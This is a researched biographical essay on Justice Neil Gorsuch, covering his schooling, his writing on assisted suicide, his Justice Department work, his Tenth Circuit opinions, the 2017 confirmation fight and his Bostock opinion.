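# Neil Gorsuch: A Professional Biography

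## Education, law practice and the Justice Department, 1985 to 2006

Neil McGill Gorsuch (born August 29, 1967, in Denver) is an associate justice of the Supreme Court of the United States. President Donald Trump nominated him in early 2017 to fill the seat left empty by Antonin Scalia's death, and he took office on April 10. For almost eleven years before that, he was a federal appeals judge in Denver. He has written an academic book on assisted suicide and, later, books for general readers. Before becoming a judge, he was a law clerk, a graduate student in legal philosophy, a trial lawyer in Washington and, for about a year, a senior official in the Justice Department.

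Most federal cases start in a district court, before a single judge. The losing side can appeal to a court of appeals, which usually sits in panels of three and reviews the legal rulings without hearing the evidence again. Gorsuch's former court, the Tenth Circuit, hears appeals from six western states. The Supreme Court is above the appeals courts, but its nine justices choose nearly all of their cases and take few, so an appeals court's decision is usually final. Judges at all three levels hire law clerks, typically recent graduates who spend about a year researching cases and helping to draft opinions.

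As a textualist, Gorsuch reads statutes by the ordinary meaning their words had when Congress enacted them, not by their purpose or drafting history. Originalism applies much the same approach to the Constitution. The American Civil Liberties Union's *On the Nomination of Judge Neil M. Gorsuch* called originalism an outlier theory, pointing out that most justices start from text and history but accept that constitutional meaning develops over time. Its main objection was that a strict originalist would have upheld racial segregation, because there is little evidence that the people who adopted the Fourteenth Amendment meant to end it. Gorsuch disagrees about the history. According to a senator's question in *Questions for the Record* (2017), he testified at his 2017 hearing that *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, got the original understanding right.

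Natural law is the view that reason can discover some moral truths whether or not any legislature has enacted them. A judge can believe that and still be a textualist, since what a statute means and whether it is just are separate questions. Natural law is relevant here mostly because of what Gorsuch studied at Oxford.

### Columbia, Harvard and the clerkships

Gorsuch entered Columbia University in 1985 and took a heavier course load than usual to finish his BA in three years, in 1988. He was an outspoken conservative on a liberal campus. He wrote for the *Columbia Daily Spectator* and in 1986 co-founded *The Fed*, a satirical paper meant as a conservative alternative to the existing ones. He earned his JD from Harvard Law School in 1991, in the same class as Barack Obama. At Harvard he was an editor of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy* and belonged to the Harvard Defenders and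 the Prison Legal Assistance Project.

He then clerked for David Sentelle, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 1991–92, and at the Supreme Court in 1993–94. *Judge Neil M. Gorsuch*, a 2017 White House biography, lists the second clerkship as being for "Byron R. White (Retired)" and Anthony Kennedy. White had just stepped down and was sitting with the Tenth Circuit as a visiting judge, as retired justices may do on lower courts, so Gorsuch spent part of the year working on appeals at the court he would later join. He also worked for Kennedy, in a group of clerks that included Brett Kavanaugh. In 2017 Gorsuch became the first justice to serve alongside a justice he had clerked for.

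Published accounts differ on when Gorsuch was at Oxford. The Justice Department's *Résumé*, from 2006, lists 1993 to 1995, but this can't have been an unbroken stay because it also puts him at the Supreme Court in 1993–94. The Federal Judicial Center's *Gorsuch, Neil M* confirms the clerkship years and gives only the date of the degree, 2004. An author's note that Gorsuch published in 2000 gives 1992–1995. He most likely spent a first year at Oxford in 1992–93, between his two clerkships, and returned after the second. He finished the doctorate almost a decade later, while practicing law.

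### The argument against assisted suicide

Gorsuch attended Oxford on a Marshall Scholarship and studied under John Finnis, the leading figure in new natural law theory. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin explained in The New Rambler Review that Finnis owes much to Catholic thought but tries to defend his conclusions on grounds a non-believer could accept. One of Finnis's central claims is that human life is a basic good, worth having in itself and not only for what a person can do with it.

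Gorsuch built his thesis, *The right to receive assistance in suicide and euthanasia* (2004), on that claim. He had already published much of the reasoning in *The Right to Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia* (2000), an article in his old Harvard journal. Princeton University Press published the book version, *The Future of Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia*, in 2006, and a dispute over copied passages in it broke out in 2017.

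The article starts from two 1997 cases, *Washington v. Glucksberg* and *Vacco v. Quill*, in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld state bans on assisting a suicide. Unlike most people, Gorsuch considered the matter unsettled, because several concurring justices had left open whether a state could enforce such a ban against a terminally ill adult who wants to die. He expected the next round of the debate to depend on history, fairness, autonomy and utility. He found little historical precedent for a right to help in dying.

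The argument from fairness was harder to answer. The law lets patients refuse treatment, even food and water, knowing that they will die, so it should arguably also let them take a lethal drug. Courts had answered that the disease kills the patient who refuses treatment. Gorsuch thought this reasoning slippery. If a driver knows a child will run into the road and times his car to arrive at that moment, nobody would say that "speed" caused the death. He also rejected the distinction between acting and omitting to act, because a doctor who omits readily available care commits malpractice, and removing a feeding tube can be described as either an act or an omission. The British House of Lords relied on that distinction when it allowed doctors to stop feeding Tony Bland, a young man left in a vegetative state by a stadium crush. Gorsuch agreed with Lord Mustill, who said the distinction left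 the law "morally and intellectually misshapen."

The argument therefore depends on intention. Gorsuch gave the example of an office worker who goes on vacation knowing for certain that colleagues will have to work late, but not intending that they do. A person can also intend something as a means to an end, and does so if the plan would fail without it. Jack Kevorkian, the Michigan doctor who claimed to have helped more than 130 people die, said he wanted only to relieve suffering. But when a potassium chloride drip failed to kill one patient, he ran off to find a canister of carbon monoxide. Death was his means of relieving suffering, so he intended it. Eisenhower, by contrast, knew the D-Day landings would kill many of his own soldiers, but their deaths were not part of his plan.

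This leads to the rule at the center of the thesis and the book: "the intentional taking of human life by private persons is always wrong." The phrase "private persons" excludes war and executions. Patients may still refuse treatment, since their aim may be only to go home or to be free of tubes and pain. For patients who can't decide for themselves, Gorsuch wanted clear and convincing evidence of their best interests before anyone withdraws care, according to *The Future of Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia*, a review of the book in First Things.

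Justice John Paul Stevens had already called the distinction "illusory" in *Glucksberg*. A doctor who switches off a machine may want the patient dead, he wrote, and a doctor who prescribes a lethal dose may want only to ease pain. Gorsuch replied that refusing care need not involve any wish to die, whereas assisting a suicide by definition does. That seems right, but it doesn't make intentions any easier to identify. In one of Gorsuch's own examples, Timothy Quill, a New York doctor, prescribed barbiturates to a cancer patient who admitted that she might someday use them to kill herself. A grand jury declined to indict him, and the state disciplinary board dropped the matter because the drug was also a proper treatment for her insomnia. Under Gorsuch's rule, the prescription would be wrong only if the doctor wrote it to help her die.

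The autonomy argument had won in the trial court in Washington State, where Judge Barbara Rothstein reasoned that choosing how to die is as intimate a decision as choosing whether to have an abortion. Philosophers usually support such claims with two principles: that the state should stay neutral between citizens' ideas of a good life, and that it may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Gorsuch conceded that these principles would require legalization, but objected that they would require far too much, because neither limits the right to people who are dying. In the book he made this objection to Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who favored allowing physician-assisted suicide. In passages reproduced by the law blogger Ann Althouse (2017), Gorsuch argued that Posner's view would tend toward legalizing "any act of consensual homicide," including duels and mass suicide pacts.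 The objection works well against someone who relies on autonomy alone, but less well against someone who treats autonomy as one requirement among several or who accepts the wider right.

To assess the argument from utility, Gorsuch looked at places that had tried legalization. The Dutch Supreme Court had allowed doctors an "emergency defense" since 1984. The patient's request had to be voluntary and lasting, the suffering had to be intolerable with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor had to consult an independent colleague. But someone has to decide that a patient's condition is hopeless, and in a passage quoted by Jonathan Imbody (2017), Gorsuch wrote that the doctor's verdict on the patient's quality of life becomes "the ultimate justification for killing."

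Oregon's voters approved assisted suicide in 1994, by 51 percent to 49, and the law took effect in 1997. Gorsuch singled out the Oregon case of "Helen," a breast cancer patient in her mid-eighties who was neither bedridden nor in great pain. Her own doctor refused to help her die, and another refused because he thought she was depressed. Her husband then called an advocacy group, Compassion in Dying, and its medical director took up her case. The case suggests that a safeguard that depends on a doctor's judgment is weak if the family can keep looking for another doctor, but one case can't show how often this happened. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who posted a related Gorsuch article on his blog, fairly described that article in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cautionary Thoughts About Legalizing Assisted Suicide* (2005) as raising important concerns without purporting to prove that the bans should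 stay.

The British physician Raymond Tallis reviewed the book in the *Times Literary Supplement* in January 2007. He had chaired the ethics committee of the Royal College of Physicians while it debated Lord Joffe's bill to legalize assisted suicide for the terminally ill (Prest 2007). Tallis thought a well-drafted law could prevent the slippery slope Gorsuch feared by requiring that the wish to die be both objectively reasonable, which rules out people who are merely tired of life, and the patient's own, which rules out killing those who can't consent. He also argued that Gorsuch's principle went too far. In the English case of *Re B*, a mentally competent woman paralyzed from the neck down asked doctors to switch off her ventilator. Tallis complained that Gorsuch would give no legal weight to her judgment that her life was not worth living.

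Volokh took up the slippery-slope point on The Volokh Conspiracy. The woman in *Re B* was not dying, yet Tallis thought she was entitled to end her life. He also thought that stopping treatment is morally the same as giving a lethal drug. Together, those views extend assisted dying beyond the terminally ill, in the same review in which he dismissed the risk of extension. Volokh's point is a good one, but it shows only that eligibility can expand, and many people would welcome expanding it that far.

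Gorsuch's published answer on *Re B* is the one he had given Stevens in 2000, that a patient can refuse a ventilator because she rejects the machine, without aiming at death. This doesn't cover a patient who refuses in order to die. Gorsuch did write that his principle explains where treatment may be withdrawn "and where it may not," so he seems to have accepted that it would rule out some refusals. Tallis's complaint is strongest in those cases. The philosopher Frances Kamm later answered the book's objections in *Four Arguments for Physician-Assisted Suicide and the Objections of Gorsuch*, partly by defending assisted suicide on grounds other than the relief of suffering.

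### Law practice and the 2005 essay

In 1995 Gorsuch joined Kellogg, Huber, Hansen, Todd & Evans, a small, two-year-old litigation firm in Washington. He was an associate until 1997 and a partner from 1998 to 2005. He handled commercial matters involving contracts, antitrust, securities fraud, and civil suits under the federal racketeering statute. One client was the Colorado billionaire Philip Anschutz, a connection that later led Gorsuch to recuse himself from a Supreme Court case.

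Gorsuch also wrote for the press. In 2002 he criticized the Senate for stalling the appeals court nominations of Merrick Garland and John Roberts. A 2005 piece for *National Review*, *Liberals ’n’ Lawsuits*, later drew more attention. In it he agreed with David von Drehle of *The Washington Post*, a self-described liberal whose column had called constitutional lawsuits a "wasting addiction" among progressives. Gorsuch acknowledged that such suits had won essential civil rights victories, above all *Brown*, but thought that liberals now routinely went to court over gay marriage, school vouchers and assisted suicide. His 2000 article had similarly described assisted suicide campaigners turning to judges after losing referendums. He thought the habit of suing was bad for the country, the courts and Democrats, who were neglecting voters in favor of judges whom Republican presidents would increasingly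 appoint.

The ACLU asked why Gorsuch criticized only liberals, since conservatives also sue when they lose in Congress, and cited the challenges to the Affordable Care Act. That example is a little unfair, because he wrote the essay five years before the Act passed. The ACLU's more serious objection is that the Bill of Rights exists to protect some things even when their defenders lose elections, so losing an election can't by itself be a reason to stay out of court. Gorsuch made an exception for "extraordinary cases" but didn't explain how to recognize one. The law professor Alan Chen, in *Judge Gorsuch and the Role of Public Interest Litigation in our Democracy* (2017), found the essay more nuanced than the usual conservative complaint because it argued that liberals would achieve more through democratic politics, which was similar to what some critics on the left had said.

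### The Justice Department

Gorsuch left the firm in June 2005 to become principal deputy to Robert McCallum, the associate attorney general and the department's third-ranking official. The office supervised the civil, civil rights, antitrust, environment and tax divisions. Gorsuch's self-appraisal from that November, in the Justice Department's *Gorsuch DOJ War on Terror Documents*, includes work on avian flu liability, Indian water rights, a policy on bulletproof vests and an immigration appeal that he briefed himself. But much of the job was litigation arising from the war on terror. He helped coordinate the effort to block the release of photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib, and he worked on the defense against a lawsuit by Khalid El-Masri over his secret detention by the CIA.

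He visited the prison at Guantánamo Bay that November and afterward proposed that federal judges hearing the detainees' cases go too. A visit would make them "more sympathetic to our litigating positions," he wrote in an email quoted in The Hill's *Gorsuch once recommended that federal judges visit Gitmo*.

His most disputed work concerned the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005, which combined two very different measures. Senator John McCain's amendment banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of prisoners. Senator Lindsey Graham's amendment barred federal courts from hearing habeas corpus petitions from Guantánamo, which prisoners use to make the government justify holding them. It gave detainees a narrower procedure instead, in which a military tribunal would review their status and one court in Washington would hear appeals. Gorsuch helped coordinate the department's work on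 the Graham amendment. On December 16 he emailed a White House lawyer that "the Administration's victory is not well known," and attached a magazine article arguing that the law would shield torturers because prisoners could no longer complain of torture to a judge.

A signing statement sets out how a president reads a law he is signing. Gorsuch favored one that would describe the McCain amendment as "essentially codifying existing interrogation practices." He wrote that this would "inoculate" the administration against later criticism for not changing its interrogation policy enough. Senator Dianne Feinstein raised a problem with this in *Questions for the Record*. A May 2005 Justice Department memo had concluded that waterboarding and sleep deprivation were lawful under the same standard that the amendment used, so a law that only codified existing practice would change very little.

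Gorsuch answered that he had been a lawyer advising a client, and that the view that the Act codified existing policy was the client's. He recalled that some officials, perhaps in the vice president's office, had wanted a more aggressive statement, while he and the State Department's legal adviser had wanted a gentler one. In a separate set of *Questions for the Record* (2017), he told Senator Richard Durbin that he did not recall what he had known at the time about specific interrogation policies. As for the "victory," he said he had welcomed rules that Congress and the president had made together, when some in the administration thought Congress should not make any.

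The civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer (2017) told the Senate that Gorsuch had helped make the administration's case that neither Congress nor the courts could check the president's war powers. The ACLU, which opposed those policies, accepted that his role was "the representation of a client" and asked only that senators question him carefully about it. That seems fair for the court filings, since lawyers defend positions they might not hold. It fits the emails less well, because lawyers don't have to sound pleased on a client's behalf. Talking Points Memo reported that at his 2017 hearing he said he was "proud of" his work on the Graham amendment because it had passed with broad support from both parties. But the emails and his answers also place him among the officials who wanted Congress involved.

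On June 29, 2006, the Supreme Court rejected part of the department's position in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, holding by five votes to three that the Graham amendment did not apply to cases already pending. Officials began drafting a bill in response, and Gorsuch reviewed a version of it, though he later described his part as limited. The eventual law, the Military Commissions Act, passed after he had left the department, and in 2008 the Court struck down its bar on habeas petitions.

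Anschutz recommended Gorsuch for a Tenth Circuit vacancy in January 2006. On March 16, Harriet Miers, the White House counsel, proposed his name to President George W. Bush in a memo now among the White House's *Anschutz recommends Gorsuch* papers. Bush nominated him on May 10, and the Senate confirmed him by voice vote on July 20. Justice Kennedy administered the oath when Gorsuch started work at the Byron White courthouse in Denver.

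## Tenth Circuit opinions and the 2017 confirmation

The Senate confirmed Gorsuch to the Tenth Circuit by voice vote in 2006, which left no record of how individual senators voted. By the time Trump nominated him to the Supreme Court ten and a half years later, Gorsuch had helped decide well over 2,000 appeals, and both parties searched them for evidence.

Counts of Gorsuch's work on the Tenth Circuit vary depending on whether they cover every appeal he took part in, all written opinions, or only published ones. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, cited roughly 2,700 cases and 240 opinions, 175 of them for the majority, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The 2,700 cases are appeals in which Gorsuch took part, whether or not he wrote the opinion. Quartz's *Supreme Court nominee Neil Gorsuch's 10 most significant cases, according to Gorsuch* gave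 a figure of 3,000 such appeals, including 1,800 criminal cases. Another figure, 212, covers only published opinions, which bind later panels. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, reviewed about 900 written opinions, a total that makes sense only if it includes short rulings that settle a case without setting a precedent.

The Congressional Research Service (2017) compared Gorsuch with six Tenth Circuit colleagues who were active throughout the same period. Other judges dissented from 12 of his 778 majority opinions, or 1.5 percent, the lowest rate of the seven. The highest was 4.4 percent. He dissented in 33 of 2,060 cases, or 1.6 percent, which put him in the middle of the group. The White House used the 1.5 percent figure to present him as a mainstream judge and added that he had been in the majority 99 percent of the time. But by its own count 97 percent of his cases were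 unanimous, so almost any judge on that court would have been in the majority about as often. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the senior judge on each panel assigns the opinions, so Gorsuch may have received few of the contentious ones in his early years. His views are easier to see in the few cases where he wrote separately.

### *Gutierrez-Brizuela* and Chevron deference

The case that Gorsuch later listed first among his ten most significant involved two conflicting immigration provisions. One lets the Attorney General grant lawful residence to people who entered the country illegally. The other requires people who have entered illegally more than once to spend ten years outside the country before they can get lawful residence. Congress didn't make clear which provision takes precedence when both apply to the same person.

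In 2005 the Tenth Circuit decided that the Attorney General could still grant residence without the ten-year wait. In 2007 the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, decided the opposite. Normally the court's reading would have prevailed. But under Chevron deference, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, a judge first asked whether a statute was ambiguous (step one) and, if it was, accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge (step two). In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court added that an agency could adopt its own reading of an ambiguous statute even after a court had settled on a different one. So in 2011 the Tenth Circuit gave up its interpretation and accepted the Board's.

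Hugo Gutierrez-Brizuela had applied for residence in 2009, after the Board's decision but before the court deferred to it. The Board wanted to apply its rule to him, but in *Gutierrez-Brizuela v. Lynch* (2016), Gorsuch held for a unanimous panel that it could not. He reasoned from the Supreme Court's doctrine that an agency choosing among reasonable readings on policy grounds is making law with power delegated by Congress. Since new statutes normally govern only future conduct, so should the agency's rule, which had no force in the Tenth Circuit until the court approved it in 2011. In 2009 Gutierrez-Brizuela could either apply under the court's existing decision or leave the country and start his ten-year wait abroad. If the new rule applied to him retroactively, he would lose seven years that he could have spent on the wait.

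The Board objected that it could then never disagree with a court, because the old precedent would defeat every attempt to apply a new reading. Gorsuch answered that a court could approve the new reading for future cases and still decide the current one under the old reading. Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Tenth Circuit vs. Brand X* criticized this for turning *Brand X* "almost entirely on its head," since the Supreme Court had called the agency the authoritative interpreter of an ambiguous statute. That reading of *Brand X* is fair, but it doesn't address the problem of notice. Gutierrez-Brizuela had a binding decision in his favor, and the Board had declined in 2007 to say whether its rule applied in the Tenth Circuit.

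Gorsuch wrote a concurrence to his own majority opinion, urging the Supreme Court to reconsider Chevron deference. The concurrence attracted more notice than anything else he had written, according to Steinberg's *Judge Gorsuch and Chevron Doctrine Part I*.

Gorsuch relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, in which Congress gave courts the job of interpreting statutes and overturning agency action that conflicts with them. Under Chevron, a judge decided only whether a statute was ambiguous and whether the agency's view was reasonable, and might never decide what the statute meant. Gorsuch called Chevron "a judge-made doctrine for the abdication of the judicial duty."

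Gorsuch also argued that the framers of the Constitution gave elected legislators the job of making rules for the future and politically insulated judges the job of applying those rules to past disputes. An agency that could make, apply and enforce rules might change the law on people who had already acted. Ordinary people would have to guess whether a court would find a statute ambiguous and the agency's reading reasonable, then watch for the agency to reverse itself after the next election. The Supreme Court already refused to defer to the government's reading of criminal statutes, and Gorsuch saw no principled reason to treat civil ones differently.

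Chevron's defenders argued that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it intends the agency to fill the gap with a policy choice, so the agency isn't taking over the judge's job and a court that defers is following Congress's wishes. Gorsuch called that intention a fiction, because Congress had never expressed it and had assigned interpretation to the courts. He also doubted that Congress could give away its lawmaking power. The Supreme Court requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and he could not see what principle guides an agency that may adopt one reading today and the opposite tomorrow.

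Courts often keep mistaken precedents because people have relied on them, but Gorsuch thought nobody could safely rely on Chevron, since it let agencies change their interpretations of the law. In a world without Chevron, he wrote, "very little would change — except perhaps the most important things." Agencies could still offer their views, and courts could adopt the persuasive ones.

The case for deference is stronger than he allowed. Many ambiguities are technical, and agencies employ specialists in subjects that judges meet only occasionally. Roll Call's *Supreme Court Nominee Neil Gorsuch Copies and Pastes* (2017) described progressive groups' worry that courts would stop deferring to experts on the environment and labor. The justices in *Chevron* had also argued that if a statute leaves a policy choice open, officials who answer to an elected president should make it rather than unelected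 judges. And a judge who concludes that Congress left a question to the agency has arguably interpreted the statute.

Gorsuch's best response is that Congress can say so when it wants an agency to decide, but that doesn't help much with statutes like the two in this case. The Tenth Circuit read them one way in 2005 and agreed in 2011 that they could be read the other way. Someone has to choose between the readings, and a judge's choice of the "best reading" isn't obviously less political than an agency's choice. Gorsuch's argument based on the Administrative Procedure Act was stronger. Hickman (2019) noted that even Scalia, once among Chevron's strongest supporters, acknowledged in his last years that it might conflict with the Act. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in 2024.

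### A trucker, a felon, a family business and a schoolboy

Five weeks before *Gutierrez-Brizuela*, Gorsuch had objected to the use of Chevron in *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), the case that would cause him the most trouble at his hearing. According to the Tenth Circuit's opinion, Alphonse Maddin was driving a truck through Illinois one night in January 2009 when his trailer's brakes froze. The heater in his cab didn't work. About two hours later, his torso was numb and he couldn't feel his feet. His supervisor told him to either drag the trailer with its brakes locked or stay with it until a repair truck came. Maddin unhitched the trailer, drove off, and returned to meet the repairman. TransAm fired him within a week for abandoning the trailer.

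Federal law forbids a company to fire an employee who "refuses to operate a vehicle" because he reasonably fears serious injury. The Labor Department ruled for Maddin, a truck driver fired by TransAm. Two of the three judges deferred to the department's view that a driver who refuses to use a vehicle as ordered is refusing to operate it, even if he drives it. Gorsuch dissented, arguing that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "operate" as causing a machine to work, and Maddin had made his truck work. He compared Maddin to an employee who may refuse to operate an office computer but can't use it to write a novel. He wrote that it was not for judges to decide whether TransAm had been wise or kind. He also noted that the department had never asked for Chevron deference.

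The majority responded by citing a different dictionary, which defines "operate" as controlling the functioning of something. Under that definition, a driver who waits with his rig still controls it, so Maddin refused to operate the rig when he left the trailer behind. Gorsuch reasonably worried that this reading needs extra words about the manner of driving that Congress didn't write. But the text was not as plain as he claimed if two dictionaries could support opposite results. The option he thought the law protected was to sit still in the cold, and TransAm did not dispute that this was dangerous. The union lawyer Guerino Calemine (2017) told the Senate that the dissent trivialized life-or-death issues at work.

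The same attention to wording favored a criminal defendant in *United States v. Games-Perez* (2012). Miguel Games-Perez had pleaded guilty in a Colorado court under an arrangement that could spare him a conviction, and the judge had told him that he would hopefully leave the courtroom without one. Federal prosecutors later charged him with having a gun as a felon. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" violated the ban, but under Tenth Circuit precedent the government had to prove only that he knew he had a gun, not that he knew he was a felon. Gorsuch followed that precedent on the panel because it bound him, but he dissented when the full court refused to reconsider it. Being a felon was the first element of the crime and having the gun was the second, and he did not think "knowingly" could apply to the second without applying to the first. To the objection that felons could escape punishment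 by claiming ignorance, he answered that Congress had written the requirement. The Supreme Court took the same view of the statute in *Rehaif* (2019).

In *Hobby Lobby v. Sebelius* (2013), a case heard en banc, the Green family and its companies objected on religious grounds to Affordable Care Act regulations that required them to cover four kinds of contraception they believed could destroy a fertilized egg. The majority held that the companies counted as "persons" under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act and would probably win. Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote a concurrence arguing that the Greens also had a claim as individuals. Their claim concerned complicity, or how far a person may go in helping others do what he thinks is wrong. Gorsuch would not let a court redraw the line that the family's faith had drawn, even though many people found its views offensive. His book had dealt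 with a similar question, what a person is responsible for when someone else acts. Critics' strongest objection to the result was that women would lose coverage because of an employer's beliefs. The Supreme Court affirmed 5 to 4 in 2014.

*Thompson R2-J School District v. Luke P.* (2008) concerned an autistic boy in Colorado who had made progress at school but couldn't apply what he learned at home. His parents moved him to a residential school and asked the district to pay. They won before two administrative judges and a federal district court. Gorsuch reversed, writing for the panel that the education a district owes a disabled child must provide benefits that are "merely" more than *de minimis*, or trivial. On March 22, 2017, the third day of his Supreme Court confirmation hearing, the justices unanimously rejected that standard in *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District*, another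 Colorado family's case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a school must offer a program reasonably calculated to let a child make progress appropriate to the child's circumstances, and that a child offered only trivial progress could hardly be receiving an education at all.

Gorsuch told the senators that a 1996 precedent had bound him and that he was sorry if he had been wrong. The precedent did contain the words "more than *de minimis*," but Gorsuch had added "merely," which made a low standard sound even lower.

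In the questionnaire he gave the Senate in February, Gorsuch wrote that, as far as he could recall, no higher court had ever reversed an opinion of his or upheld one while seriously criticizing it, according to an answer quoted by The Washington Times. This was accurate for the opinions he wrote himself. Of about 180 published majority opinions, the Supreme Court had fully reviewed one, a 2009 ruling on restitution for a crime victim, and had affirmed it 5 to 4. He disclosed that the Court had also vacated his 2007 opinion in *United States v. Sanchez* and sent the case back in light of a newer decision. The justices had unanimously reversed a tax ruling that he joined but did not write. In two 2012 cases, they had also rejected the position he took in a dissent on whether a defendant can complain of bad legal advice about a plea bargain. *Endrew F.* wasn't a reversal either, because it left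 the judgment in Luke's case alone. But with only one opinion fully reviewed, very little can be concluded from this record about how often he was right.

### The vacancy and the nomination

Scalia died on February 13, 2016. Within hours Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader of the Senate, announced that the Senate would not consider a nominee until after the presidential election, as Alliance for Justice's *The Gorsuch Record* (2017) recounted. President Barack Obama nominated Merrick Garland, the chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, on March 16. The Judiciary Committee held no hearing, and the nomination lapsed on January 3, 2017. Republicans argued that voters should decide who filled the seat. Democrats replied that voters had already elected Obama, whose term had ten months left, and some called the seat stolen. Gorsuch had complained in 2002 that the Senate had stalled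 an earlier nomination of Garland.

Gorsuch was not on the list of 11 possible nominees that Trump published in May 2016. "We didn't know Judge Gorsuch," Leonard Leo of the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump’s Supreme Court Whisperer*. His name appeared in September, when the list grew to 21. After the election, Leo contacted Gorsuch on December 2, according to the 68-page questionnaire described in Howe (2017), *Gorsuch submits Senate questionnaire*. Gorsuch met Vice President-elect Mike Pence, the future White House counsel Donald McGahn and other advisers on January 5, and Trump on January 14. McGahn told him on January 27 that he would be the nominee. Trump called on January 30 and announced the choice the next day. When Senator Sheldon Whitehouse later asked in writing which outside groups had helped him prepare for the hearing,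 Gorsuch mentioned advice from senators, officials, former clerks, friends and family, but named no group.

The ten cases he listed as his most significant included several in which he had sided with people against the government. One involved a Native American prisoner who wanted to use a sweat lodge, and another involved federal agents who had walked past "no trespassing" signs to knock on a man's door. He did not list *TransAm* or *Luke P.* Roll Call noticed that some of his other answers, including the description of his law practice, repeated his 2006 questionnaire word for word.

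### The hearing and the votes

The hearing opened on March 20 and lasted four days. Democrats repeatedly raised *TransAm*. Senator Richard Durbin said that the weather that night was "not as cold as your dissent." Senator Al Franken argued that judges should not apply a statute's plain words when the result would be absurd. Gorsuch had written in 2016 that a broad version of that principle would let judges override clear statutes in the name of Congress's purpose. On the last day the committee heard from Luke's father, Jeff Perkins (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Senate Hearing 115-208*, 2018). Hannah Smith, a religious liberty lawyer testifying in support of Gorsuch, cited the sweat lodge case as one the "little guy" had won.

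Senators learned less about his views on decided cases. Gorsuch said he would have walked out the door if Trump had asked him to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, but he wouldn't say whether *Roe* was correct. Senator Richard Blumenthal noted that Gorsuch had endorsed *Brown* but refused to endorse the cases behind the right to privacy. William Marshall, a law professor, made the same objection to originalism as the ACLU, adding that supporters of the Fourteenth Amendment had also supported segregated schools in the District of Columbia. Nominees of both parties decline to discuss cases that might come before them, but an exception for a popular precedent like *Brown* is harder to defend.

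The Republican case rested on his credentials, his easy confirmation in 2006 and his near-constant agreement with colleagues appointed by presidents of both parties. Neal Katyal, who had represented the Obama administration at the Supreme Court, introduced him at the hearing and supported him. Democrats objected to the treatment of Garland and to rulings that they thought favored companies over workers. Their leader, Charles Schumer, also argued that Trump's attacks on judges called for an unusually independent nominee. People For the American Way's *The Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Judge Neil Gorsuch* (2017) emphasized the stakes on a court then split four to four on union organizing and on religious objections to contraceptive coverage. Gorsuch's agreement with colleagues on routine appeals did not show how he would vote on those issues.

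On April 3 the committee approved him 11 to 9 along party lines. The next day Politico reported that passages in his 2006 book closely followed other writers' work without crediting them. The longest match was with a 1984 law review article by Abigail Lawlis Kuzma about "Baby Doe," an Indiana infant with Down syndrome who died after his parents refused surgery. Gorsuch used similar sentences and cited Kuzma's sources but not her article. Kuzma said she saw no problem, because the passages were factual and described technical medical and legal circumstances. Finnis, who had supervised the thesis, said the citations met the accepted standards of their field. Some academic experts on plagiarism disagreed. Kuzma's explanation accounts for shared medical terms better than for whole sentences that match, and Finnis was defending work he had overseen. Still, the borrowed material was background,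 and nobody showed that Gorsuch had taken the book's argument from someone else.

Ending debate on a Supreme Court nomination, known as cloture, required 60 votes at the time, and Republicans had 52 senators. Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, spoke against Gorsuch for more than 15 hours, and on April 6 cloture failed with 55 votes, from 51 Republicans and four Democrats, according to Ballotpedia's *Neil Gorsuch*. McConnell, the remaining Republican, voted no because only a senator on the winning side can ask for a second vote.

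McConnell then raised a point of order that a simple majority should be enough. The presiding officer ruled against him, as precedent required, and the Senate voted 52 to 48 to overturn the ruling. This maneuver, known as the "nuclear option," changed how the Senate applied its 60-vote rule without amending the text. Democrats had used it in 2013 for lower-court and executive nominees, but not Supreme Court nominees. Republicans could cite that as a precedent, and Democrats could answer that Republicans had kept the seat open for a year and then changed the rules to fill it. A second cloture vote, also 55 to 45, succeeded. On April 7 the Senate confirmed Gorsuch by 54 to 45, with three Democrats in favor.

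## Supreme Court opinions since 2017

Nearly all of Gorsuch's cases on the Tenth Circuit ended unanimously. The Supreme Court mostly takes questions that have divided the lower courts, so his way of reading a text affected results more often there. In *Rehaif* (2019), he joined a 7–2 majority that adopted the view of criminal intent he had taken earlier in *Games-Perez*.

### *Bostock* and "because of sex"

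In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Gorsuch held for six justices that firing someone merely for being gay or transgender violates Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ruling covered three firings. A Georgia county had dismissed Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company had dismissed an instructor days after he mentioned being gay, and a funeral home had dismissed Aimee Stephens after she wrote that she would start living as a woman.

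Gorsuch was willing to assume that "sex" in 1964 meant only biological male or female. His argument rested on the phrase "because of," which courts read to mean that the result would have been different without the factor in question. If an employer has two equally good employees who are both attracted to men, and fires only the one who is a man, his sex is a cause of the firing because he would have kept his job if he had been a woman. His orientation is a cause too, but an event can have several causes, as when a car crash happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal. An employer who fires lesbians as readily as gay men is still liable. Title VII protects each "individual," so in Gorsuch's view that employer has broken the law twice.

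Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, compared the opinion to a pirate ship that "sails under a textualist flag." He wrote that words in a statute mean what they conveyed to reasonable people when Congress enacted them, and that hardly anyone in 1964 would have thought sex discrimination included discrimination against gay people. Gorsuch replied that the employers had not shown that any word had changed its meaning, only that people had failed to foresee one application of the law. He added that the Court had already applied Title VII to the harassment of men by other men, which few in 1964 had foreseen either.

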